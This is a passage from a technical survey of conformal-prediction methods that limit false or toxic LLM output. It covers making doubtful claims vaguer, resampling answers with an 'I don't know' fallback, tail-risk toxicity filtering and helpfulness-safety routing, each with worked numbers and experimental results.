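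This is far more text than the other filters keep, but the 10% is a share of claims, so many long answers could still contain an unsupported claim. A reader who checks each citation may find that acceptable. Someone who acts on the whole answer, such as a patient following instructions for a medicine, would need the stricter guarantee and would often get no answer.

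## Making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them

A claim can be wrong in one detail and right in the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the birth details from Michael Valpy's biography, although the birth year, 1942, was correct. Their theory also allows a filter to make a claim vaguer, but they tested only deletion. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces Selective Abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one and deletes it only if no version seems reliable enough.

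### From an exact date to a decade

Suppose a model writes that Valpy was born on 30 July 1942. The table shows how the claim might change. The confidence ratings and the numbers of people are invented, and the last column uses a formula explained below.

| Version | Model's confidence | People who fit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 30 July 1942 | 45% | 165 | 0.69 |
| Born in 1942 | 78% | 60,000 | 0.33 |
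| Born in the 1940s | 93% | 600,000 | 0.19 |
| Born in the 20th century | 99% | 6,000,000 | 0.04 |

At a 75% threshold, the reader sees "born in 1942", and at 90%, the reader sees "born in the 1940s". Deleting the claim would remove the birth date at either threshold.

One model carries out every step:

1. It writes an answer and splits it into claims, each with one subject and one fact.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
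3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of more general versions. The prompt asks it to change one detail at a time, starting with the one it is least sure of, so that each version follows from the one before.
4. It rates these versions, starting from its confidence in the original claim.
5. The method picks the most specific version rated above the threshold, or deletes the claim if there is none.
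6. The model merges the chosen versions into prose, leaving out any that are nearly empty.

The prompt in step 4 instructs the model to rate more general versions higher, so confidence may rise smoothly as the date is broadened from a day to a decade, even if the model has no information about when Valpy was born. The ratings still carry some information. In biographies by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, they ranked a true claim above a false one 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the best score based on word probabilities.

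### Measuring how much information remains

Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim about a person by how few people it fits:

information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) / log(all people).

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Claims that fit fewer people score higher, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone scores 0. The information in an answer is the sum of the scores of its distinct claims. Claims about cities or books are scored using counts of cities or books.

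Because of the logarithms, a claim gains 0.14 each time the number of people who fit it falls by a factor of ten. In the table, giving the exact day instead of the year adds 0.36, while giving the year instead of the decade adds only 0.14. Someone who wants to know Valpy's age needs the year far more than the day, so the measure is a poor guide to usefulness.

Wikidata's counts are also rough. When Goren and colleagues compared 500 scores with those of an AI agent that could search the web, only half were within 0.05 of the agent's. The average difference was 0.135, more than the gap between the scores for London and England. The correlation was 0.75, so the measure should work better for averages over many claims than for single claims.

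### The gain over deletion

The main experiment used 183 biography prompts from FActScore and 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark of detailed questions on 38 subjects. An agent searched Wikipedia for each claim and marked it as unsupported if it found no evidence. Goren and colleagues varied the threshold and measured the share of unsupported claims at each level of information kept. The table shows how much lower the average share was when claims were made vaguer instead of deleted, over the range of levels both methods reached.

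| Model | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.5% | 9.9% |

These reductions are relative, so 35.6% means about a third fewer errors among the claims, not a drop of 36 percentage points. The averages also include very strict thresholds, which few operators would choose because they remove most of the text.

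Part of the gain may come from dilution. Suppose an answer has ten claims and the model assigns high confidence to five of them, one of which is false. Deleting the other five leaves an error rate of one in five, or 20%. Replacing them with vaguer, true claims leaves one in ten, or 10%, but the reader still sees the same false claim. Comparing the methods at the same level of information reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because a very vague claim adds almost no information yet still counts as a whole true claim.

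The series of versions seems to matter less than letting the model be vague. Goren and colleagues also had the model freely revise each doubtful claim by removing or generalising whatever it was unsure of. Selective Abstraction did only 7% better than this on biographies and 8% better on LongFact, and no better on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Simply asking a model to answer at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty worked much worse. At the same level of information, the share of unsupported claims was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

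The method is slow because a biography has about 50 claims and the models wrote four or five versions of each. In a test on ten biographies, the average time rose from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 9 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b, even though the rewriting ran in parallel.

### A guarantee for claims

The comparison with deletion involves no guarantee, but Goren and colleagues separately propose a way to choose the threshold, which they describe as inspired by split conformal prediction. For each calibration claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the chosen version is true, or use zero if the original is true. They then apply the usual split conformal rule to these values, where n is the number of calibration claims. If a new claim is exchangeable with the calibration claims, its chosen version is true with probability at least 1 − α.

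This conformal guarantee covers a single claim, and is much weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for a whole answer. With a 10% target, a biography that starts with 50 claims could have five false ones on average. One could calibrate on whole answers instead, by finding for each answer the threshold at and beyond which its edited version contains no false claim, but the experiments don't include this.

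Exchangeability is also harder to justify for claims than for questions. If a model confuses one person with another, many claims in that biography will be wrong together. The theorem also bounds how far the error rate for a given calibration set can be from the target, but this bound uses the Beta distribution described earlier, which requires independent claims. The experiments calibrated on 30% of the prompts, or about 55 biographies with about 2,750 claims. At a 10% target, the error rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points if the claims were independent, and about 4 points if all the claims in each biography were true or false together. The real value is probably in between.

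Over 500 runs per dataset, the average error rate was close to the target, with some variation between runs. Thresholds calibrated on LongFact worked less well on biographies, but the error rates still broadly followed the targets.

### Vaguer answers to short questions

The answer to a short factual question often contains only one claim, so deletion leaves nothing. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make such answers vaguer by sampling others:

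1. A model answers the question 100 times, and GPT-4o groups the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Starting from the most common answer, GPT-4o adds the most similar ones until the set covers a chosen number of the 100.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that names Los Angeles, New York or Chicago as the largest city in the United States. If the set contains Los Angeles and New York, the two answers are replaced with "a coastal city", which is true of New York, the largest by population. The vaguer claim is easier to write if similar answers are added to the set first. For example, if the most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, then 2019 is added before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.

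A claim that covers a larger set of answers should be more likely to be true, but GPT-4o doesn't always describe the set correctly. One of the researchers checked 53 of the claims by marking which answers each one covered. About a fifth of the covered answers should have been excluded, and the claims missed about a tenth of the answers they should have covered. The error rate could therefore rise as the claims get vaguer, which would invalidate the guarantee from conformal risk control.

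Jiang and colleagues instead use Learn-Then-Test, an extension of conformal prediction that works even if the error rate rises and falls as the set size changes. For each set size, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it accepts only the sizes where the test rejects that hypothesis on the calibration data. Like the guarantee in Quach and colleagues' work, the resulting guarantee holds for all but a small fraction of calibration sets.

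The definition of an error is very lenient. The grading prompt accepts any answer consistent with the reference, including "Something" when the correct answer is "Lion" and "Somebody wrote it" as the answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. An answer with almost no content can therefore satisfy the guarantee, just as empty text does under claim deletion.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Accuracy rose steadily as the answers became vaguer. It stayed close to the guaranteed level, so the answers were not much vaguer than the guarantee required. On SimpleQA, accuracy was far higher than with abstention, where the model declines the questions it is least sure about.

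The comparison, however, doesn't control for how much information the answers give. It matches a model that declines, say, 60% of questions with one whose vaguer answers cover 60% of the samples on average. The first gives exact answers to 40% of the questions, and the second gives a vague answer to all of them. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, Llama wrongly answered Kiev. The first correct version in the paper's example is "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". This counts as a success, although it doesn't name the city.

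To check that claims lose detail as they become more accurate, Jiang and colleagues measured each claim's information as the negative logarithm of its probability given only what the question states. An exact date therefore scores higher than a decade, as it does with Wikidata counts. The average information fell steadily as the sets grew. When the researchers simply prompted Llama to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough, the answers quickly became uninformative.

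### How rewriting can mislead

A vaguer claim that follows from the original can be false only if the original is false too. Goren and colleagues checked 582 rewriting steps by hand, and in 560 the new claim followed from the original. Another 15 steps changed a different part of the claim, and in the other seven the new claim did not follow at all.

Merging the claims into prose causes further errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared 500 merged answers with the claims they should contain and judged 46 claims to be distorted. That is only 0.2% of the claims, but if each was in a different answer, 9% of the answers would contain a distortion. A target of 90% error-free answers allows errors in only 10%.

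An edited text can also mislead without containing a false claim. Qwen3-30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million in the 2010s. After editing at a threshold of 90, only the $2.8 million remained, and a reader would take it for the total. Deletion could cause the same problem. Qwen3-4B wrote, falsely, that the American footballer Darrius Heyward-Bey had won the Biletnikoff Award for the best college receiver. The strictest edit dropped that claim but still mentioned the award, adding that it "highlights the level of competition he faced". Many readers would conclude that he had won it.

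Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama to rewrite single claims directly, which avoids the sampling but loses the guarantee. One claim was that the film director Tadashi Imai died in 1999, when he died in 1991. At a middle setting, the model correctly wrote that he died between the 1960s and 2000. At a stricter one, it wrote that the date of his death is "uncertain or not specifically known", which falsely presents the model's own uncertainty as a gap in the historical record.

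### When a vaguer claim is worth having

A vaguer claim is useful if it still rules out something the reader cares about. "Born in the 1940s" is enough to place Valpy in a generation, but not to fill in a form that asks for a date of birth. gpt-oss-20b's original biography of the film director George Cukor gave the wrong birthday and birthplace, but the strictest edit correctly put his birth in the 1890s. Other claims became too vague to be useful. The same edit described Cukor as "an older adult" at the end of his life, and Jiang and colleagues' trained model replaced the number of one-day internationals played by the cricketer Carl Rackemann with "a positive integer".

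Making claims vaguer helps less when most of them are already reliable. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, had GPT-5.4 answer all 2,280 LongFact prompts. For each of the 11,705 claims, their method either keeps the claim, replaces it with one vaguer version or deletes it.

| Method | Claims with support | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% |
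| Deletion only | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Vaguer versions allowed | 98.7% | 93.8% |

The measure of detail counts every vaguer claim as 0.6 of an original one, which implies that the method made only about 260 claims vaguer. The gain of 1.3 percentage points in detail also depends on that weight, and would halve if vaguer claims counted as 0.3. Huang and colleagues use a statistical bound to limit unsupported claims, but they don't claim a full conformal guarantee because they choose among thresholds on the same data. They also warn that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy.

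Goren and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the originals. The model could look up facts online and was not told which answer was edited. It preferred the edited answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model on 25.

The result depended heavily on the model that wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the edited answer won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, it won three and lost 12, often because both versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Yet GPT-5.2's biographies had improved the most over deletion. The test did not include answers edited by deletion, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer "born in the 1940s" to no birth date.

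## Sampling another answer instead of editing the first

Deleting claims and making them vaguer both remove information from a single answer. Emmenegger and colleagues object that editing can't recover a better answer that the model would have given on another attempt. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 8 of 20 attempts. If the first attempt is wrong, a filter can at best keep its correct steps, whereas another attempt might give a complete solution. They also argue that cutting sentences from a finished text can leave it incoherent, or unlike anything the model would have written.

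Their method, published in June 2026, samples several answers and returns either one that scores well, unedited, or "I don't know". Quach and colleagues also sample repeatedly, but they give the reader a set of answers to choose from.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole answer

GPT-4o rates each claim from 0 to 1, assuming the claims before it are correct. The answer's score is the product of these ratings, and the method accepts the answer if the score is at least τ. Noh and colleagues' filter also multiplies claim scores, but it uses the product to decide how many claims to keep.

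The product of the ratings would be the chance that the whole answer is true if each rating were exactly the chance that its claim is true given that the earlier claims are, and if later ratings added no information about earlier claims. The user could then set τ to 0.9 and meet a 90% target without calibration. GPT-4o's ratings are not that accurate, so the user has to find τ from checked examples.

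The method is less likely to accept long answers, because each doubtful claim lowers the product of the claims' scores. But it needs no dependency graph for mathematics, because it never separates a step from its premises.

For some prompts, none of the model's answers may score above τ. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add "I don't know" as an extra answer that always passes and never counts as an error. It starts with a fixed weight β, and the model's own answers share the remaining 1 − β. The method removes the weight of the rejected answers and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If a share a of the model's answers passes, the chance of "I don't know" is

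β / (β + (1 − β)a).

The experiments used β = 0.1, which gives these chances:

| Share of the model's answers that pass | Chance of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| One in 20 | 69% |
| None | 100% |

The method therefore refuses one prompt in ten even when every answer passes.

In the mathematics example, suppose the 8 correct solutions and one wrong one score above τ. Each of the 20 solutions has a weight of 0.9/20 = 0.045, so the total weight of what remains is 0.1 + 9 × 0.045 = 0.505. The reader gets a correct solution 71% of the time, a wrong one 9% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. Without the method, the reader would get a correct solution 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time.

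### Calibrating the threshold

For each calibration prompt, the unmodified model writes M = 20 answers. A scorer rates every claim, and a labeller marks every answer that contains a false one as faulty. These 20 answers are enough to estimate the risk at any threshold. If A of them pass and F of those are faulty, the chance of returning a faulty answer is

H(τ) = (1 − β)(F/M) / (β + (1 − β)(A/M)).

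As with selection, this risk can rise when a stricter threshold rejects correct answers but not faulty ones. Conformal risk control does not allow such a rise. The table shows an example for an invented prompt with four possible thresholds.

| τ | Answers that pass | Faulty ones among them | H(τ) | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
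| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the remedy, the upper envelope of H. Its value at τ is the highest value of H at τ or any stricter threshold, so it never rises as τ increases. Emmenegger and colleagues calculate the envelope for every calibration prompt and apply the usual risk control rule to the average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues had proposed the same remedy in their original paper on risk control. They proved that it restores the guarantee but warned that it works well only if the loss already falls almost steadily. In the table, the remedy treats the loosest threshold's 27% risk as 49%, and many prompts like this would make calibration much too strict. Emmenegger and colleagues found that H was close to monotone in their data, so the envelope made calibration only slightly stricter.

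One alternative is to keep the ordinary rule and allow for how far it can go wrong. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that for independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and m candidate thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

√(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n·log(2m))),

provided that the strictest threshold is safe on average. In their tests on image data and simulated data, methods that allowed for sampling error controlled the risk more stably than methods that forced the loss to be monotone. But the allowance is large for small calibration sets. With 100 thresholds and 632 prompts, the number of calibration biographies that Emmenegger and colleagues used, it is 7.1 percentage points, so a user who wanted to guarantee 10% would have to calibrate at 2.9%. The envelope should therefore keep more answers when H is nearly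 monotone.

Another option is to average the losses first and then take the envelope once. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) accept a setting only if the average calibration loss meets the target there and at every safer setting. A fall in loss on one prompt can then offset a rise on another, so the rule is less strict than averaging a separate envelope for each prompt. However, the guarantee depends on how smooth the losses are and how much the chosen setting moves when one example changes.

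Prinster and colleagues also calibrate which answers a model gives, but their fallback is an older model known to be safe. They limit how much more likely any answer can be under the new model than under the old one, and choose the limit using data from the old model. This could suit a company replacing a trusted system, because users would get the old system's kind of answer where Emmenegger and colleagues' method would return "I don't know".

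### What 20 samples can guarantee

The calibration answers come from the unmodified model, while the reader gets an answer that has passed a threshold, so the two are not exchangeable. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each prompt and its 20 answers as one example. If the prompts are exchangeable, these examples are too.

For a new prompt, the model again writes 20 answers, and the method makes a weighted random draw from those that pass and "I don't know". The chance of a faulty answer is H(τ) for the new bundle, and H(τ) never exceeds its envelope. The standard argument for risk control shows that the expected envelope at the calibrated threshold is at most α. This guarantee is exact for any number of samples per prompt, as long as calibration and deployment use the same number.

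An operator might prefer to draw one answer at a time and stop at the first that passes. At β = 0.1, this takes at most ten draws on average, including draws of "I don't know". However, it can return any answer the model might give, including ones that rarely appear in a set of 20. The guarantee for this procedure is only asymptotic. The limit of the error rate is at most α as the number of answers per calibration prompt grows without bound, but the error rate for 20 answers has no guaranteed bound.

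Rare, overrated answers cause the gap. Suppose that only one in 100 of the model's answers to a prompt passes, and that this answer is false. At β = 0.1, drawing until something passes returns the false answer 8% of the time, while the estimate from 20 samples averages 6%. At β = 0.01, it returns the false answer 50% of the time, while the estimate averages 15%.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested one-at-a-time sampling on biographies, with a limit of 50 attempts. They scored prompts that reached the limit in two ways, assuming the reader got either a completely false answer or "I don't know". With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the method met its targets under both assumptions. With smaller values, it missed strict targets under the false-answer assumption. The chance of drawing 50 times without getting "I don't know" is 0.5% at β = 0.1 but 61% at β = 0.01, so many more prompts can reach the limit when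 β is small. Answering "I don't know" at the limit kept the error rate within the target for every β they tried, and most operators would probably do that anyway.

### Results on biographies and mathematics

The main experiment used 682 biography prompts from FActScore and 500 problems from MATH. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, and GPT-5.4 labelled them using the person's Wikipedia page for biographies and a reference solution for MATH problems. Emmenegger and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits, each with 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration.

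They compared their method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. This version deletes whole sentences, and it needs no second model to split the text into claims because they asked Llama to put one fact or step in each sentence.

Both methods met every target on both datasets. Targets of about 40% for biographies and 50% for MATH required no filtering, because Llama's original answers already met them. At stricter targets, the methods differed greatly in what readers received.

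On MATH, GPT-5.4 judged a solution complete if it reached a final answer that matched the reference. Refusals counted as incomplete. From a target of about 60% upward, deletion very often left solutions incomplete. The share of complete solutions fell less with sampling, and among the solutions that sampling returned, it rose as the target became stricter. Removing one doubtful sentence can spoil a proof, whereas rejecting the whole attempt allows another to be sampled, which may be better. At the loosest targets, sampling lost some complete solutions because of its built-in refusals.

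Part of the advantage may come from having more attempts. The sampling method could choose among 20 solutions, while deletion could edit only one. Applying deletion to the highest-scoring of the 20 would show how much the extra attempts matter, but the experiment didn't test this. Deletion did much better in Mohri and Hashimoto's own test on MATH, where most of GPT-4's solutions were already correct and the filter had fewer errors to remove.

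GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 5 how strongly it agreed that a biography covers the most important facts, reads as coherent prose, and would satisfy someone who asked for a short biography. As the target became stricter, the ratings of answers that were not refusals fell less sharply with sampling than with deletion. The difference was mostly in completeness and helpfulness. GPT-5.4 found both methods' texts coherent even at strict targets, so the experiment gives little evidence that deletion makes biographies incoherent.

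Comparing only non-refusals favours sampling because the two methods refuse for different people. Sampling tends to refuse when the model has little information about someone, so its remaining biographies are mostly of people the model has more information about. Deletion may still return a sentence or two about obscure people, which lowers its average. When refusals were included, the judge rated deletion higher overall.

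At intermediate targets, the two methods returned about the same number of claims per prompt, and a similar share of those claims were true. Deletion removed claims from many biographies, while sampling left the easier ones at full length and refused more of the hard ones. At strict targets, sampling returned more claims than deletion, even when each refusal counted as zero claims.

Among biographies that were not refusals, a slightly smaller share were completely error-free with sampling than with deletion. The two methods can differ in this way while meeting the same target, because refusals and empty texts count as error-free. With a 90% target, a method that returns nothing for 10% of prompts needs 89% of its other answers to be error-free, while one that refuses 40% of prompts needs only 83%. Emmenegger and colleagues attribute the difference between sampling and deletion to the limits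 of the model. If every answer it would give about a person contains an error, drawing again doesn't help, and the method can avoid errors only by refusing.

The quality of the scorer and the model made surprisingly little difference. On biographies, replacing GPT-4o's stated confidence with the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" gave similarly useful sampled answers. On MATH, Emmenegger and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, to score answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The method still met its targets, and the solutions were only somewhat less useful, mainly at strict targets.

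### Is an edited answer better than a refusal?

The judge's preference for edited biographies came partly from the questions. A refusal can't cover the most important facts about a person, so it will score badly on completeness. None of the three statements is about the biography's accuracy, so a refusal gets no explicit credit for avoiding a mistake. Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may not match what users want, and that the value of a refusal depends on how people use the system. Someone browsing may be happy with two reliable sentences, while someone writing an obituary may prefer to be told immediately that they need another source.

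AI models judged the answers in this experiment, but other evidence suggests that people dislike refusals too. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. When a model said that it lacked the knowledge or ability to answer, its chance of winning fell by 20 percentage points. The drop was also 20 points when GPT-4o was the judge, and 29 points when Llama 3 70B was. People may therefore also give "I don't know" low ratings in an experiment like this one. But refusals on Chatbot Arena mostly competed with ordinary answers, which are more attractive than a biography with half its sentences missing, and voters may not have noticed when those answers were false.

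People seem to accept editing. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 participants answer questions after reading AI-generated biographies. Each read either the original text, the text with its doubtful or reliable parts highlighted, or a version with the doubtful parts removed or made vaguer. Removing the doubtful parts or making them vaguer increased trust, and participants thought the answers were just as good.

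These edits were better than a real filter's would be. Human fact-checkers had identified the false claims, and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand, so participants did not see texts that had lost many true claims by mistake. The study supports editing the text over leaving the errors in, but because it included no refusals, it doesn't show whether readers would prefer a heavily cut biography to "I don't know".

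### The cost of drawing 20 answers

For each new prompt, the model writes 20 answers instead of one, which took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor. GPT-4o scores the answers one claim at a time, so 20 biographies with ten sentences each need 200 ratings, while deletion with the same scorer needs ten. Emmenegger and colleagues note that sampling becomes inefficient when high-scoring answers are rare. They suggest looking for better samplers, such as sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several partial answers in parallel and can drop unpromising ones before finishing them.

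Calibration is expensive too, because the labeller has to check all 20 answers to every prompt. With 632 calibration biographies in each split, that makes 12,640 texts, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers per dataset by hand. Few organisations could pay people to check so many, so in practice the guarantee will usually depend on an AI labeller's judgement. For biographies, GPT-5.4 had to mark a sentence as true if Wikipedia supported every claim in it, and as false if Wikipedia contradicted at least one. It had no instructions for claims that the article neither supported nor contradicted, which are probably common for lesser-known people with short articles.

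## Limiting toxic and harmful responses

A false claim usually damages only part of an answer, so a filter can delete it and keep the rest. Harm is harder to remove because one insult can make a whole response unacceptable, and because the harm may lie in what a passage argues, regardless of its wording. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compares two ways of prompting a model to rewrite toxic text. It warns that a narrow edit may leave the harmful proposition in place, while a freer rewrite may distort the meaning. Two conformal methods from 2025 avoid this problem by choosing among finished responses without editing them.

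### Why an average is a poor target

Suppose people rate the toxicity of two models' responses from 0 to 1. Model A scores 0.10 on each of ten prompts. Model B scores 0.01 on nine of them and 0.91 on the tenth. Both average 0.10, so a limit on the average would not distinguish them, even though only Model B gave a highly toxic response.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, which Catherine Chen, Jingyan Shen, Zhun Deng and Lihua Lei presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. CVaR, a measure from finance, is the average loss among the worst outcomes. The user chooses a level β, and the CVaR covers the worst 1 − β of outcomes, so β = 0.8 means the worst fifth.

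| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80th percentile | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, β = 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Model B's CVaR is the average of its two highest scores, 0.91 and 0.01. Model B looks safer when the models are compared by their 80th percentiles, because a percentile doesn't measure how bad the responses beyond it are.

If each response is scored 1 if harmful and 0 otherwise, and fewer than one in ten are harmful, the CVaR at β = 0.9 is ten times the fraction of harmful responses. A CVaR limit of 0.15 then allows at most 1.5% of responses to be harmful.

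### Calibrating an automatic toxicity score

People can't rate every response before a user sees it, so the method filters responses with an automatic toxicity score and uses human ratings only for calibration. The model writes several candidate responses to each prompt, and the filter keeps those whose machine score is below a threshold λ. Here are four invented candidates for one prompt:

| Response | Machine score | Human rating |
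|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the candidates that pass, or zero if none does. At λ = 0.05 only response 1 passes, and the loss is 0.05. At λ = 0.5 the first three pass, and the loss is 0.60. Raising the threshold λ can only add candidates, so it never lowers the loss.

The machine score badly underrates response 2. Any threshold that excludes it also excludes response 3, which people find harmless. The method makes the threshold strict enough to allow for the machine's mistakes, but doesn't correct them. As with claim scores, the guarantee still holds when the machine score is poor, but the user loses many acceptable responses.

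To set the threshold, Catherine Chen and colleagues calculate the CVaR of the calibration losses at each λ and add a margin for sampling error. They pick the highest λ at which this total is within the target α, both there and at every stricter threshold. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply because it requires the risk to be a simple average over examples, and the CVaR depends on which examples fall in the tail.

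The margin assumes that the estimated CVaR is roughly normally distributed, which is true only for large calibration sets. The main guarantee is therefore asymptotic. As the number of calibration prompts grows, the chance that the true CVaR is within the target approaches a value of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small probability that the user chooses. The method also needs a lot of data because it estimates the tail. With 1,000 prompts and β = 0.9, the estimate depends mostly on the worst 100. Two alternative margins are valid for any sample size, but they lead the method to reject more responses.

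### What the user sees

The user gets one of the passing candidates, unedited, or a refusal if none pass. The operator can pick any passing candidate, such as the one with the lowest machine score or the most informative one, because the loss is already calculated for the worst choice. Actual toxicity will therefore often be lower than the guarantee requires.

Drawing one response at a time and showing the first that passes takes the least computation. If a share p of the model's responses to a prompt passes, this takes 1/p draws on average, so a few difficult prompts can account for most of the draws. For example, if half the responses to one prompt pass but only one in 20 to another, the average across the two prompts is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 draws. As with Emmenegger and colleagues' method, the guarantee does not cover responses drawn beyond the number used in calibration.

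The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing whether models continue them with toxic text. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each prompt. Catherine Chen and colleagues dropped awkward and repetitive responses and kept at most 32 per prompt. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with δ = 0.05, targets from 0.15 to 0.35, and β at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Meeting these targets required substantial filtering, since the CVaR was about 0.81 after removing the most toxic 1% of scores and still about 0.36 after removing the top 10%.

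All three margins kept the CVaR within every target on the test prompts, though stricter targets required more draws. The asymptotic margin came closest to the target and needed the fewest draws, and its advantage grew with β.

The "human" scores for these responses came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in another dataset. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on how much data the retraining used. The method needed less sampling as the correlation rose. Real raters may disagree with a classifier in less regular ways than two versions of the same classifier disagree with each other. Detoxify also scored each response without its prompt, so it could miss a polite "yes" to a racist question.

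The experiment measured toxicity and sampling cost, but not helpfulness. A released response is complete and in the model's own words, so it avoids the gaps left by deleting claims, but some users will still get less useful responses. According to the paper, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable at work but fine in a historical study. A historian who asks for examples of wartime propaganda could get a bland response or a refusal from a filter calibrated on general prompts.

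### Choosing between a helpful model and a cautious one

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, treat helpfulness as a separate goal. A Primary model rates the options by how well they serve the main goal, and a Guardian, which can be another model or a person, rates them by safety.

The Primary scores every available reply for helpfulness, and those within λ of the top score form a shortlist. If the shortlist has only one reply, the user gets it. Otherwise the Guardian picks the safest reply on the list. Suppose λ = 0.62 and the Primary gives two replies scores of 0.90 and 0.20. The gap of 0.70 is larger than λ, so the user gets the first reply without any safety check. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.50, both replies make the shortlist and the Guardian picks the safer one.

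The loss is

L(λ) = (Guardian's top score among all replies) − (Guardian's top score on the shortlist).

The loss measures the drop in safety when the Primary leaves the safest reply off the shortlist. A larger λ lengthens the shortlist, so the loss never rises as λ grows, and conformal risk control can choose the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss at or below α. This guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. But it only covers safety relative to the available replies, so the loss can be zero even when all of them are dangerous.

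Overman and Bayati also prove that, under some smoothness conditions, no other threshold on the Primary's score gap would do noticeably better on the main goal within the same risk limit. A rule that used other information, such as the topic of the prompt, could do better.

### Helpfulness given up for safety

The main safety test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. People had marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and had graded the harm in each from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 prompts where the more helpful reply was not the safer one and the grades differed. GPT-4.1 acted as the Primary, with instructions to ignore safety. The Guardian chose the reply with the lower harm grade. Overman and Bayati ran 30 trials, calibrating on 500 prompts and testing on another 500 in each.

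The table shows how much more harmful the chosen reply was than the safer one on average (the excess harm), and how often the chosen reply was the one people had found more helpful. The random router sends prompts to the Guardian by chance, at whatever rate gives the same excess harm.

| Policy | Excess harm | More helpful reply chosen | Same, random router | Prompts the Guardian decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
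| Primary alone | 0.68 | 51.9% | – | 0% |
| α = 0.50 | 0.48 | 44.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| α = 0.30 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 28.8% | 72% |
| α = 0.10 | 0.08 | 21.4% | 19.9% | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | – | 100% |

The excess harm stayed within every target. The paper uses B = 1 in the risk control rule, but a strict guarantee would require B = 3 because the excess harm can be as high as 3. With 500 calibration prompts, this changes the condition by only 0.004. At α = 0.30, the method removed almost two-thirds of the excess harm and kept 63% of the Primary's matches with the more helpful reply.

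At equal harm, calibrated routing chose the more helpful reply one to four percentage points more often than random routing. The gain may be small partly because GPT-4.1 identified the more helpful of two replies only 51.9% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

Calibrated routing also needed the Guardian more often than random routing did. At α = 0.30, it sent 72% of prompts to the Guardian, while a random router could reach the same excess harm by sending 64%. The replies that the Primary chose on its own were more harmful than its average choice, so on these prompts a clear lead in helpfulness was associated with greater harm. If the Guardian is a paid reviewer, an operator would have to weigh the cost of the extra reviews against the few extra helpful replies.

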